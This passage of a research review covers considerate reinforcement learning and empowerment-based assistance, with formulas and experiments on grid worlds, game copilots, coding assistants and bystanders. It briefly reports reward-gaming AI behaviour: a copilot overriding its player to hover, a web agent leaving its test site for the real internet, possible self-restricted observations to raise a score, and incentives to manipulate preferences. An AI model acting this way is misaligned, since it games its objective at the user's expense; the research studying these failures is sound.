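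The no-negative-change version comes nearest to a rule against harm. Since min(V(s′), V(s₀)) equals V(s₀) minus any loss, the formula can be rewritten as

$$F_{\text{no harm}}(s') = \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s_0) \;-\; \sum_{V} P(V)\,\max\big(V(s_0) - V(s'),\, 0\big)$$

The first sum is fixed before the agent acts. The second is the average loss, with gains counted as zero. This has the same form as relative reachability, but uses other agents' prospects instead of the acting agent's own. If each person has a separate value function, one person's gain cannot offset another's loss.

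A value function is a total, so benefits can offset harms within it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy may still cause negative side effects while "doing just enough good to counterbalance them". A robot could use up someone's milk and then wash their dishes, saving them as much trouble as it had caused. The person's value would return to its starting level and the robot would incur no penalty, even though the person never agreed to the exchange. If one value function covers a whole household, the robot can also offset harm to one member by benefiting another. Even when nothing offsets a harm, the agent will still cause it if the reward for its task outweighs the penalty.

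The starting state is also a crude baseline, because using it penalizes the robot for changes it did not cause. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left better baselines to later work.

### How much weight to give others

The largest experiments use a grid called Craft-World, the workshop with a single key. Two agents each have to make a box, which takes wood, a hammer and the key to the factory. In the first experiment, the agents worked one after the other. The acting agent learned a policy for each of 700 values of α₂ between 0 and 7, with α₁ at 1. When α₂ was zero, it left with the key. With small positive values, it returned the key on its way out. With larger values, it left the key near the door where the next agent would come in, and carried extra wood to the factory, losing 12 points.

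These last favours reduced the acting agent's reward by more than they increased the other's, so the average reward of the two agents fell. This is expected because, with both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the agent is already maximising the sum of the two rewards. A higher weight cannot increase that sum.

In the second experiment both agents work at the same time. The acting agent can no longer wait until the end to find out how the other fares, so it receives a share of the other agents' expected rewards at every step:

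$$r_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s')$$

The inner sum runs over the possible reward functions of agent i, each weighted by its probability. The other agent follows a fixed routine, and if the key is missing it waits for someone to return it. It loses 100 points if it can never make its box. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found three patterns of behaviour:

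| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | Acting agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

In the first row, the acting agent leaves with the key. In the second, it returns the key after using it, and in the third, it lets the other agent use the key first. By returning the key, the acting agent loses 1 point and the other agent gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. By letting the other agent go first, the acting agent loses 8 points and the other gains 8, so this is worthwhile only when the other agent's points count for more than the acting agent's own. A very small amount of consideration therefore produces most of the benefit, and going from the second row to the third only moves the waiting from one agent to the other.

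*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more apparent regard for other AI models' welfare when it had to give up less to help them.

The thresholds in Craft-World also depend on the units of each agent's reward. If the designer divides the other agent's losses by 100, so that 90 points become 0.9, the threshold for returning the key rises from 1/90 to about 1.1. An agent that gives both rewards equal weight now leaves with the key, even though the other agent's situation hasn't changed. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recognise this as a classic philosophical problem about comparing different people's utilities. The caring coefficients could in principle correct for differences of scale, but the researchers say the right values may be hard to determine.

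### Several people at once

When a machine affects several people, the designer can give each of them a separate coefficient. The score for the state the machine leaves behind, which already includes the weights, is then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

where V_j^(i) is the j-th guess about agent i's value function, and P(V_ij) is the probability that the guess is right.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a machine, a neighbour and a passer-by each have to cross a grid to the same exit, losing 1 point per step. The shortest path runs through the neighbour's garden, and the neighbour loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The machine gives the passer-by the same weight as itself. If it gives the neighbour a weight of 0, it walks through the garden. At a weight of 1, it goes round. At a weight of 10, it loses 50 points to build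 a fence, which forces the passer-by to take the longer path too. Keeping the passer-by out saves the neighbour 20 points, which is too little to justify the fence at a weight of 1 but counts as 200 at a weight of 10.

The machine goes round the garden because the neighbour's 20 points outweigh a few extra steps, though it appears to be respecting a boundary like the fenced yard in Critch's list. If the detour took three steps and the neighbour would lose only 1 point, the machine would cross at a weight of 1. The formula also treats a fence the neighbour asked for the same as one the machine put up uninvited, because the neighbour's reward is the same in both cases.

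Adding up weighted values also allows a large benefit to one person to outweigh a loss to another. An alternative is to look only at the person who would end up worst off:

$$\min_i\; \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

Unlike the worst-case version, which is pessimistic about the machine's guesses, this version averages the guesses about each person and then takes the person with the lowest result. The coefficients have an odd effect when the values are positive. If two people's expected values are 10 and 12 and their coefficients are 2 and 1, the products are 20 and 12, so the machine focuses on the second person, who is better off and has the lower coefficient. When the values are negative, as in most of the experiments, a higher coefficient does give a person more protection.

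Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest a more gradual alternative in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, where pluralistic alignment means making an AI system fit the values of people who disagree with one another. Their alternative, the generalised Gini function, gives larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns. They also propose letting the members of a subgroup vote to combine their value functions into one.

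A single score at the end can still hide long periods in which someone gets nothing. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose checking along the way. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food, and the score is the product of these counts. If each dinner suits one friend, an even split over the first ten gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, while a split of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 gives only 6. If any friend never gets their choice, the score is zero. Klassen and colleagues also warn that people with similar preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give a machine an incentive to manipulate what people want. The original method avoids this by assuming the value functions are fixed.

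### Preserving what others can do

One version of considerate reinforcement learning replaces returns with skills, meaning tasks that other agents know how to carry out. Each skill has an initiation set I, the states from which someone can start it. The agent's score is the probability that the next agent will be able to start the skill it wants to use:

$$F_{\text{skills}}(s') = \sum_{I} P(I)\,\mathbf{1}[\,s' \in I\,]$$

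The symbol **1** equals 1 if the final state is in the set and 0 otherwise. If all skills are equally likely, the score is proportional to the number of skills others can still start, as in the simplest measures of options. If the list contains only skills that others could have started before the machine arrived, the machine has a reason to preserve existing abilities but no reason to add new ones.

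In the test, five people may need to collect a package from a locked mail room, and the machine has to leave the key in one of three places. With the weight α₂ at 1, it chose the nearest, a room that only two of the five could enter. At 5 it chose a room open to four of them, and at 25 it chose the common area, which all five could use. The person with access to the fewest rooms could therefore reach the key only at the highest of the three weights. Each additional person who can reach the key is worth α₂/5 steps to the machine, which is 1 step at a weight of 5 and 5 steps at a weight of 25.

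The skills formula does not depend on how much anyone enjoys collecting a package, so it requires less knowledge of people's wishes than a value function does. It also gives full credit to every skill that can be started, however many steps the skill takes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention a variant that multiplies each skill by the return it would bring, which again requires knowing what the person values.

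### Changing what others know

A machine can also reduce someone's wellbeing by changing what they know or believe. If it moves the dishes to another cupboard, they are still within reach, but a person who looks in the old place will not find them. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extended the method to such cases. The value function becomes V(h, s), where h is what the person has observed so far and s is the actual state. The person's choices depend on h, and the results of those choices depend on s.

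They tested this in another simulated kitchen, where the person could not see inside closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The robot needed utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, and did not know which the person would want next. A robot that considered only its own reward put everything in the cupboard that was quickest for it, and a person looking for the dishes lost 7 points. A person who habitually checked only one cupboard never found them. A robot that wrongly assumed the person could see everything put both sets in the cupboard nearer to the person, and someone looking for the utensils lost 1 point. With the new formula, the robot lost 4 points by returning each item to where the person expected it, and the person lost nothing.

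In another scenario, the robot took a detour around a "Wet Floor" sign that it would otherwise have knocked over. It lost 2 points by taking the detour, but the person avoided a fall that would have lost them 10.

True beliefs can also do harm. In the last scenario, a cupboard contained food past its expiry date. If the robot left the door open, the person would see the food, fail to notice that it had expired, eat it and fall ill, for a total loss of 8 points. The considerate robot closed the door. Ignorance helped the person here, but the robot would be rewarded for leaving a person ignorant or causing a false belief whenever that raised the person's return. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula cannot directly penalise causing false beliefs, because beliefs count only through their effect on later reward.

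The paper also describes a weaker no-harm cap, which applies to the average over all the robot's guesses about a person's value function instead of to each guess separately. Suppose the robot has two equally likely guesses, each with a starting value of −10, and its action would change them to −4 and −16. With separate caps, the −4 counts as −10, so the average falls to −13, a loss of 3. With a single cap, the average is still −10, so the robot receives no penalty for an action that may leave the person much worse off.

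### Where the value functions come from

All of these formulas require a set of value functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not try to explain how to obtain a realistic one. They assumed that a designer could build it by observing the environment, running simulations or asking large numbers of people. Klassen and colleagues later pointed to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave. If the set is wrong, the machine can do harm while pursuing something nobody wants. A designer could also abuse the method by setting a caring coefficient so that the machine aims to reduce someone's wellbeing.

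Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tried to do without other agents' value functions by returning to the idea of swapping places. Their agent learns Q-values for N random reward functions, as in attainable utility preservation, and uses them to evaluate the other agent's situation:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q_i(s^{\text{other}}, a) - Q_i(s^{\text{other}}, \varnothing)\Big)$$

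Considerate reinforcement learning measures the average change in the other agent's prospects compared with doing nothing. Because the method uses random rewards, the other agent need not share the acting agent's task. A separate penalty covers losses to the acting agent's own prospects, which discourages damage when nobody else is present.

The test is based on an old Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang breaks a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal in a grid that contains vats, some with a person trapped inside. When the vats were empty, an agent with only its task reward left 3.8 per cent of them intact, while an agent with both extra terms left 99.2 per cent intact. In a layout where rescuing a trapped person required a detour, an agent with only the task reward and the side-effect penalty never rescued anyone, while the agent with both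 extra terms succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time.

The agent is rewarded for the rescue only if gains to others are left uncapped. A person who is trapped from the start has a low starting value, and the no-negative-change formula penalizes decreases from that value without rewarding increases, so the agent would earn nothing for freeing them.

The agent's estimate of the other's situation still comes from its own experience. It can learn that a vat is a trap because it gets stuck when it enters one. Tong and colleagues argue that agents in the same environment can expect similar results from interacting with it, but the peanut kitchen is a counterexample. A machine without a peanut allergy never learns from its own experience that traces of peanut matter, so it would leave the kitchen unusable for the next person with one.

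## Does increasing a person's empowerment help that person?

Considerate reinforcement learning requires an account of what other people want, which designers often don't have. An assistant could instead try to give a person more control over what happens next and let them choose the goal. Researchers have tried this in grid worlds, video games and code editors, usually checking whether the person reaches their goal more often.

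### Clearing a path

Du and colleagues describe a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could guess where the person is going and carry them there, or it could move the objects and let them walk. To encourage a robot to clear the way, they added the person's empowerment to its reward:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

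Here s_a is the assistant's state and s_h is the person's state. The original reward covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c_emp sets how much the person's empowerment counts. The bonus depends on how many different outcomes the person can bring about. For example, a robot might control four doors, where one is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place. The robot earns the same bonus for opening the remaining door and either of those two as it does for opening all four.

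Du and colleagues tested this in a grid world where blocks trap a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal square. Only the assistant can move the blocks, and it sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. For comparison, they built an assistant that used goal inference. It kept a list of candidate goals and updated the probability of each one as the person moved. They ran 100 trials of each set-up and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

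| Assistant | Person in corner: success (mean steps) | Person in centre: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, right goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, right goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance in place of empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
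| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

The averages leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps covers only the half of trials in which the person reached the goal. Goal inference failed when the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The person then stopped beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, and neither moved again before time ran out. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would move the block away, because the block limits where the person can go.

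The empowerment assistant was slower because it did not favour the direction the person wanted. The test also suits this assistant well, because a trapped person needs a way out whatever their goal is, and an assistant can help with that without knowing the goal.

### A copilot for a difficult game

Du and colleagues also tested their method with real people in the video game Lunar Lander. The player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which most people find very hard. A copilot program received the player's inputs and could override them. It could not see the flags, but it had a record of the player's last 20 actions and earned a reward for successful landings. One version also earned a bonus for empowerment, which Du and colleagues approximated by simulating 10 random flights from the current state and taking the variance of the final positions.

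They first tried the copilots with simulated pilots that had different faults. A pilot that took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of games when flying alone. Its success rate was 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the empowerment copilot. For a pilot that often repeated its previous action, the empowerment bonus made no real difference, with success rates of 38.4 per cent without it and 37.3 per cent with it.

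Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, after 25 practice games. Players could improve with practice, so Du and colleagues balanced the order of the two copilots across players. On average, players succeeded in 17 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowerment copilot. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier, giving it an average score of 6.4 out of 7 and the ordinary copilot 5.55.

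The evidence that players had more control is weaker. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions asked. Players' comments suggested that the empowerment copilot made the craft more stable but gave them less control of the left and right thrusters. Because the player and the copilot steer the same craft, the variance of its random flights measures how freely the craft can move, not how much of that movement the player causes.

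The weight on the bonus also had to be small. Du and colleagues used 0.001 and found that when the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered instead. A hovering craft can still go to many places, whereas a landed one can't go anywhere.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested helpers that maximize another agent's choice, using the measures that a machine can estimate by watching. The other agents were programs, most of which had learned to pursue a goal before the helper began training. The helper received no direct reward when these agents reached their goal.

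In one grid world, an apple lay behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. Helpers that looked many steps ahead and gave enough weight to the future did well in both, holding the door open in the first world and moving to a distant square in the second.

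Helpers that looked only one step ahead but gave weight to later rewards blocked the entrance to the corridor. An agent in a corridor has few moves available, so these helpers preserved its choice of moves by keeping it out, which also kept it from the apple. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method with every horizon from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor free only at horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both worlds. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the results were inconsistent because the method's approximation mixes the helper's own options with those of the agent it is meant to help.

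Larger tests went better. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper that maximized its partner's immediate choice, the variety of the partner's next actions, did about as well as one that received the partner's own reward. Immediate choice was also higher when the partner earned more reward. The partner averaged 55.3 per cent of its maximum immediate choice and 94.3 per cent of its maximum reward with a cooperative companion, compared with 19.1 and 4.0 per cent with one that acted at random.

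In a game of tag, three helpers trained to increase a fleeing agent's choice learned to shield it from its pursuers. The pursuers caught it less often than when the helpers were trained on the fleeing agent's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the choice-based reward changes at every step, whereas the fleeing agent's reward changes mostly when a pursuer catches it. In both games, they calculated the choice measure directly from the other agent's policy instead of having the helper estimate it, so the results do not show how well a helper would do from observation alone.

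A test without any movement helps to explain why choice can stand in for what an agent wants. A helper distributed three types of resource between two consumers, each of which disliked one type. When it distributed them at random, consumers tried 33.6 per cent of the time to use a resource they did not have. The rate fell to about 8 per cent with most of the helpers that maximized choice, and also with a helper trained on the consumers' real preferences. Each consumer picked at random between the two resources it liked, so giving it more choice was nearly the same as giving it what it wanted. This would not hold for an agent that only ever wanted one resource.

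### Measuring the effect of a person's actions

Simulating many random futures becomes impractical in large worlds. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks to estimate effective empowerment, which is how much information a person's actual actions carry about the future.

Their method learns three representations, which are lists of numbers that summarize a situation. The first, φ, summarizes the current state together with the actions of the assistant and the person. The second, φ′, leaves out the person's action. The third, ψ, summarizes a later state. During training, the networks see some pairs of a situation and a later state that really followed it, and other pairs that do not belong together. They learn to give the real pairs a higher score, which is the inner product of the two representations. This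 is called contrastive learning. The assistant's reward is the difference between two such scores:

$$r = \big(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big)^{\top} \psi(s^+) \approx \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)} + \text{constant}$$

Here a^R is the assistant's action, a^H is the person's action and s⁺ is the later state. The ratio is how much more likely the later state becomes once the person's action is known. If turning left makes the person twice as likely to end up in the kitchen, the ratio is 2 and the reward is 1 bit, leaving aside the constant. If the same thing would have happened whatever they did, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The assistant learns to keep these rewards high over time, so it can accept a low reward now to give the person more influence later.

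Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and how well people do by their own standards:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\gamma}(\pi_H, \pi_R)} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J}(\pi_H)$$

The left side is the square root of total effective empowerment. On the right, 𝒥 is the reward the person collects, averaged over all the things they might want, β describes how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones, and e is the constant 2.718. The inequality sets a minimum for the average reward. To double that minimum, the assistant has to quadruple effective empowerment.

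The proof assumes that the future counts for nearly as much as the present, that the person could eventually reach any state, and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is strong, because people care a great deal about some states and not at all about most others. The result also holds only on average, so an assistant could raise the minimum and still make things worse for a person with a particular goal.

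In Du and colleagues' block world, the two methods eventually did equally well with two blocks. With more blocks, up to ten, Myers and colleagues' assistant did much better, and Du and colleagues' assistant did worse than one that acted at random. A harder test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate recorded play, and the scores are the average rewards in three kitchens.

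| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. This gave the person's action more effect, but filling the second pot might have produced a meal sooner.

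Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people. It has to observe a person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them. The researchers warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping anyone. Their experiments had one assistant and one user, with no third party whom the help might harm. Yang and colleagues note that most earlier work has the same setup.

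### Coding assistants

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These models often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. A programmer who accepts it has to spend time finding and fixing the mistake. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

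Their method starts with finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how likely the text that follows is, one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It then picks the longest continuation that is still likely enough:

$$i^* = \max\big\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\big\}$$

Here ℓ₁:ₙ is the text so far, i is the length of the continuation, π̂ is the probability according to the language model, and η is a threshold. With η at 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.5, the first three together have a probability of 0.94, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.47. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

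Entropy is linked to empowerment because a token cannot carry more information into the future than its entropy. A programmer typing predictable text is therefore exercising little effective empowerment, and loses little if the assistant types it instead. Entropy is a rough guide, because not every unpredictable token is an important decision. A variable's name can be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does.

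Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models on another model's solutions to 4,138 programming problems. They then tested the trained assistants on 554 competition problems, with a language model acting as the programmer. In each round, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added a few tokens. With Gemma 3 27B as the programmer, an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B helped solve 17.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 7.0 per cent for the best alternative version of the same assistant. Keeping suggestions short did not produce this effect by itself. An untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had 65 per cent of its suggestions accepted, against 67 per cent for the trained one, but the programmer solved only 6.4 per cent of the problems with it.

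Ellis and colleagues' headline figure is a 192 per cent increase in the success rate over an assistant they had fine-tuned in a more ordinary way. The increase over the strongest alternative in each of their six comparisons ranged from 10 to 151 per cent, and the smallest increase was about the size of the statistical error. All the comparisons were between assistants, so they do not show how the simulated programmer would have done alone.

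In a separate double-blind study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the empowerment assistant, with a much looser threshold of η = 4. The other was the same model without the empowerment training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
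| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

All the differences Ellis and colleagues tested were statistically significant except relevance. Participants seem to have preferred fewer interruptions. On these averages, each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from the empowerment assistant and about 21 from the other. Ellis and colleagues did not report whether people solved more problems with the empowerment assistant, and they acknowledge that everyday programming differs from competition problems.

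People's preferences are also an uncertain guide to whether an assistant is good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with more of this potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by whether people see the world accurately and act on their own values, not by how many options they have. Someone who sends a partner a message that a chatbot wrote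 could have written their own, so their empowerment in the technical sense has not changed. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests a related quality, for example whether a chatbot can guide a student towards an answer without giving it away.

### Does more control mean more success?

If empowerment is worth increasing, agents with more of it should generally be better at reaching their goals. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) examined this for AI agents themselves in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They estimated empowerment with a contrastive method like that of Myers and colleagues, adding a step that turns text into numbers so that two descriptions of the same situation count as one state. In small puzzles where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates and the calculated values had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. A rank correlation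 is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

In these puzzles, agents with more effective empowerment also earned more reward. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment in a grid world fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and performance also fell. They then tested agents on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents do tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites. The fourth, a shop, showed no clear relationship, possibly because the agents found the right pages easily but had trouble reasoning about prices. With all four sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

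Two of the exceptions show that an assistant rewarded for maximizing a user's empowerment by this measure could earn reward for giving the user many different ways to fail. On an imitation of the forum Reddit, one model did badly but had high empowerment, because in 40 per cent of its attempts it left the test site and browsed the real internet. In a customer-service test for a retailer, the weakest models had the highest empowerment. They invented tool commands, and each one produced a different error message, so their actions carried a lot of information about what happened next.

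Mutual information still tracked reward better than a simple measure of variety did. Over the whole customer-service benchmark, effective empowerment correlated with reward at 0.71, while the entropy of the states the agents visited correlated with it at −0.71, because the better models made fewer distinct tool calls. The benchmark involved only three models, so a few results could change these figures a lot.

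Effective empowerment may be more useful for spotting important moments. In one test, an agent had to find a hidden username and password to log in to a shop's control panel. Effective empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent entered valid details and −0.094 bits when it entered invalid ones. The negative value comes from estimation error. Song and colleagues suggest that developers could use such jumps to notice when an AI agent gains access to something it should not have.

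### When options get in the way

The main objection to empowerment as a form of help is that people often have to give up options to get what they want. Myers and colleagues concede this and give the example of a family who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from having one.

The conflict that made the Lunar Lander copilot hover can also arise at a railway station. A person on a platform who can board any of four waiting trains has 2 bits of empowerment. Once aboard, they have none for a long time, because they cannot change trains. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points when the person boards the train they want, and c points per minute for each bit of empowerment the person has. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, keeping the person on the platform forever is worth 2c/(1 − 0.9), or 20c. If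 c is above 0.5, this is more than the 10 points for letting them board, so the assistant has an incentive to hold them back.

Preserving options is less prone to this problem than maximizing them. An assistant that loses points only for options it removes itself has no reason to stop the person from boarding. It might still refuse to help them carry a heavy suitcase onto the train, because without its help they would have stayed on the platform with all four options.

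Even when nobody has to give anything up, empowerment can favour useless options, because it doesn't account for Sen's point that options differ in worth. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that there is no limit to how strongly it can favour them. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and an assistant decides which of two sets of controls will work.

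One set of controls is a board of seven switches unrelated to the person's goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 possibilities per step and 8³ = 512 sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the other set, the person can achieve one of four goals at any one of the three steps, or do nothing, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore gives the person the switches, and they cannot achieve any of their goals. Adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large. Goal-attainment power, a measure Heitzig helped to design, is higher for the second set.

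Effective empowerment would avoid this problem if the person ignored the useless switches, because it counts only the actions they actually take. But a fixed goal lowers the score just as a strong habit does. A person who always walks straight to the same train scores zero, whether or not the assistant helps them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that maximizing information requires some randomness, while pursuing a goal well usually means acting less randomly. Myers and colleagues' guarantee depends on people having varied goals and not always choosing the best action.

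Information measures also don't depend on whether the outcome is the one the person wanted. Suppose a device has two buttons, and each produces the result on its label 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. An observer who sees the result learns 0.9 bits about which result the person wanted. If someone swaps the wires, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, because each result still comes from only one button. But a person who still trusts the labels now never gets what they want. They would probably adapt in time, but the score gives the assistant no reason to fix the wiring.

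These examples are extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared three measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The measures were empowerment, revelation (how much outcomes revealed about a person's goal), and a guaranteed minimum for revelation that depends on how attainable the goals are. The same state scored highest on empowerment and revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance. For revelation and the guaranteed minimum, the figure was 41.8 per cent. The measures are clearly related, but an assistant that maximized one would often choose a different state from one that maximized another. The environments were also favourable, since every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was miswired.

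### Combining options with goals

Several researchers have suggested ways to use what the assistant knows about a person's goal without relying on it completely. Du and colleagues propose combining empowerment with goal inference, and note that in their grid world, switching to empowerment would have rescued the people whom goal inference had left stuck beside a block. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest turning the measure into a constraint, as some learning methods do when they require an agent's behaviour to stay varied while it pursues a reward. An assistant could then help with a goal as long as the person kept a minimum of choice, and would have no reason to block a corridor to give them more. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by how likely the person is to want them. This approach ranges from treating all goals alike, when the weights are equal, to something close to ordinary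 goal inference, when one goal has all the weight.

None of these researchers has tested such a hybrid in the experiments described here, but Du and colleagues' figures suggest when one would be worthwhile. When the person was in the centre of the grid, goal inference with a short list of possible goals took an average of 2.57 steps if the list contained the right goal. If it did not, the person failed 45 per cent of the time. Counting each failure as the full 1,000 steps, goal inference beats the empowerment assistant's average of 4.8 steps only if the list contains the right goal more than 99.5 per cent of the time. If the assistant instead switched to empowerment whenever the person got stuck, and the person then arrived after 15 steps in total, the list would need to contain the right goal only about 63 per cent of the time for the hybrid to beat empowerment alone.

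## What happens to people the machine is not assisting?

The empowerment methods described so far reward a machine only for the control its user has. But a hospital robot that helps a nurse also moves among patients and other staff, and nothing in its reward stops it from taking control away from these bystanders.

*When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) raised this problem for caregiving, where technology that gives a patient more autonomy may also affect relatives and carers. A longer paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, followed in November 2025. Its 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a theorem and a much larger set of tests.

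### Measuring what a bystander loses

Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment by comparing two assistants. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment, the information that the bystander's actions carry into the future, over a whole run with the assistant under test. They then do the same with a reference assistant, which in the experiments acts at random. The drop is the bystander's loss:

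$$J_B(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, E_B(S_t;\, \pi_A)\right], \qquad D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here E_B is the bystander's effective empowerment at each step, π_A is the policy of the assistant under test, and π_ref is the reference policy. Under this definition, a bystander's loss of control counts equally whether it results from an accident or a deliberate act.

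The theorem concerns actions that help the user at the bystander's cost, such as pushing a box out of the user's way and into the bystander's. An action counts as a trade-off if it improves the user's prospects by at least δ_U and worsens the bystander's by at least δ_B. The theorem depends on how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference does:

$$\eta = \sum_{s} d(s)\,\big[\,\pi_A(\mathcal{H}(s) \mid s) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{H}(s) \mid s)\,\big]_+$$

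𝓗(s) is the set of trade-off actions in state s, and d(s) is how often the assistant visits that state, with later visits counting for less. The plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. In outline, the bystander's loss then satisfies

$$D_B \;\ge\; \delta_B\, \eta - R$$

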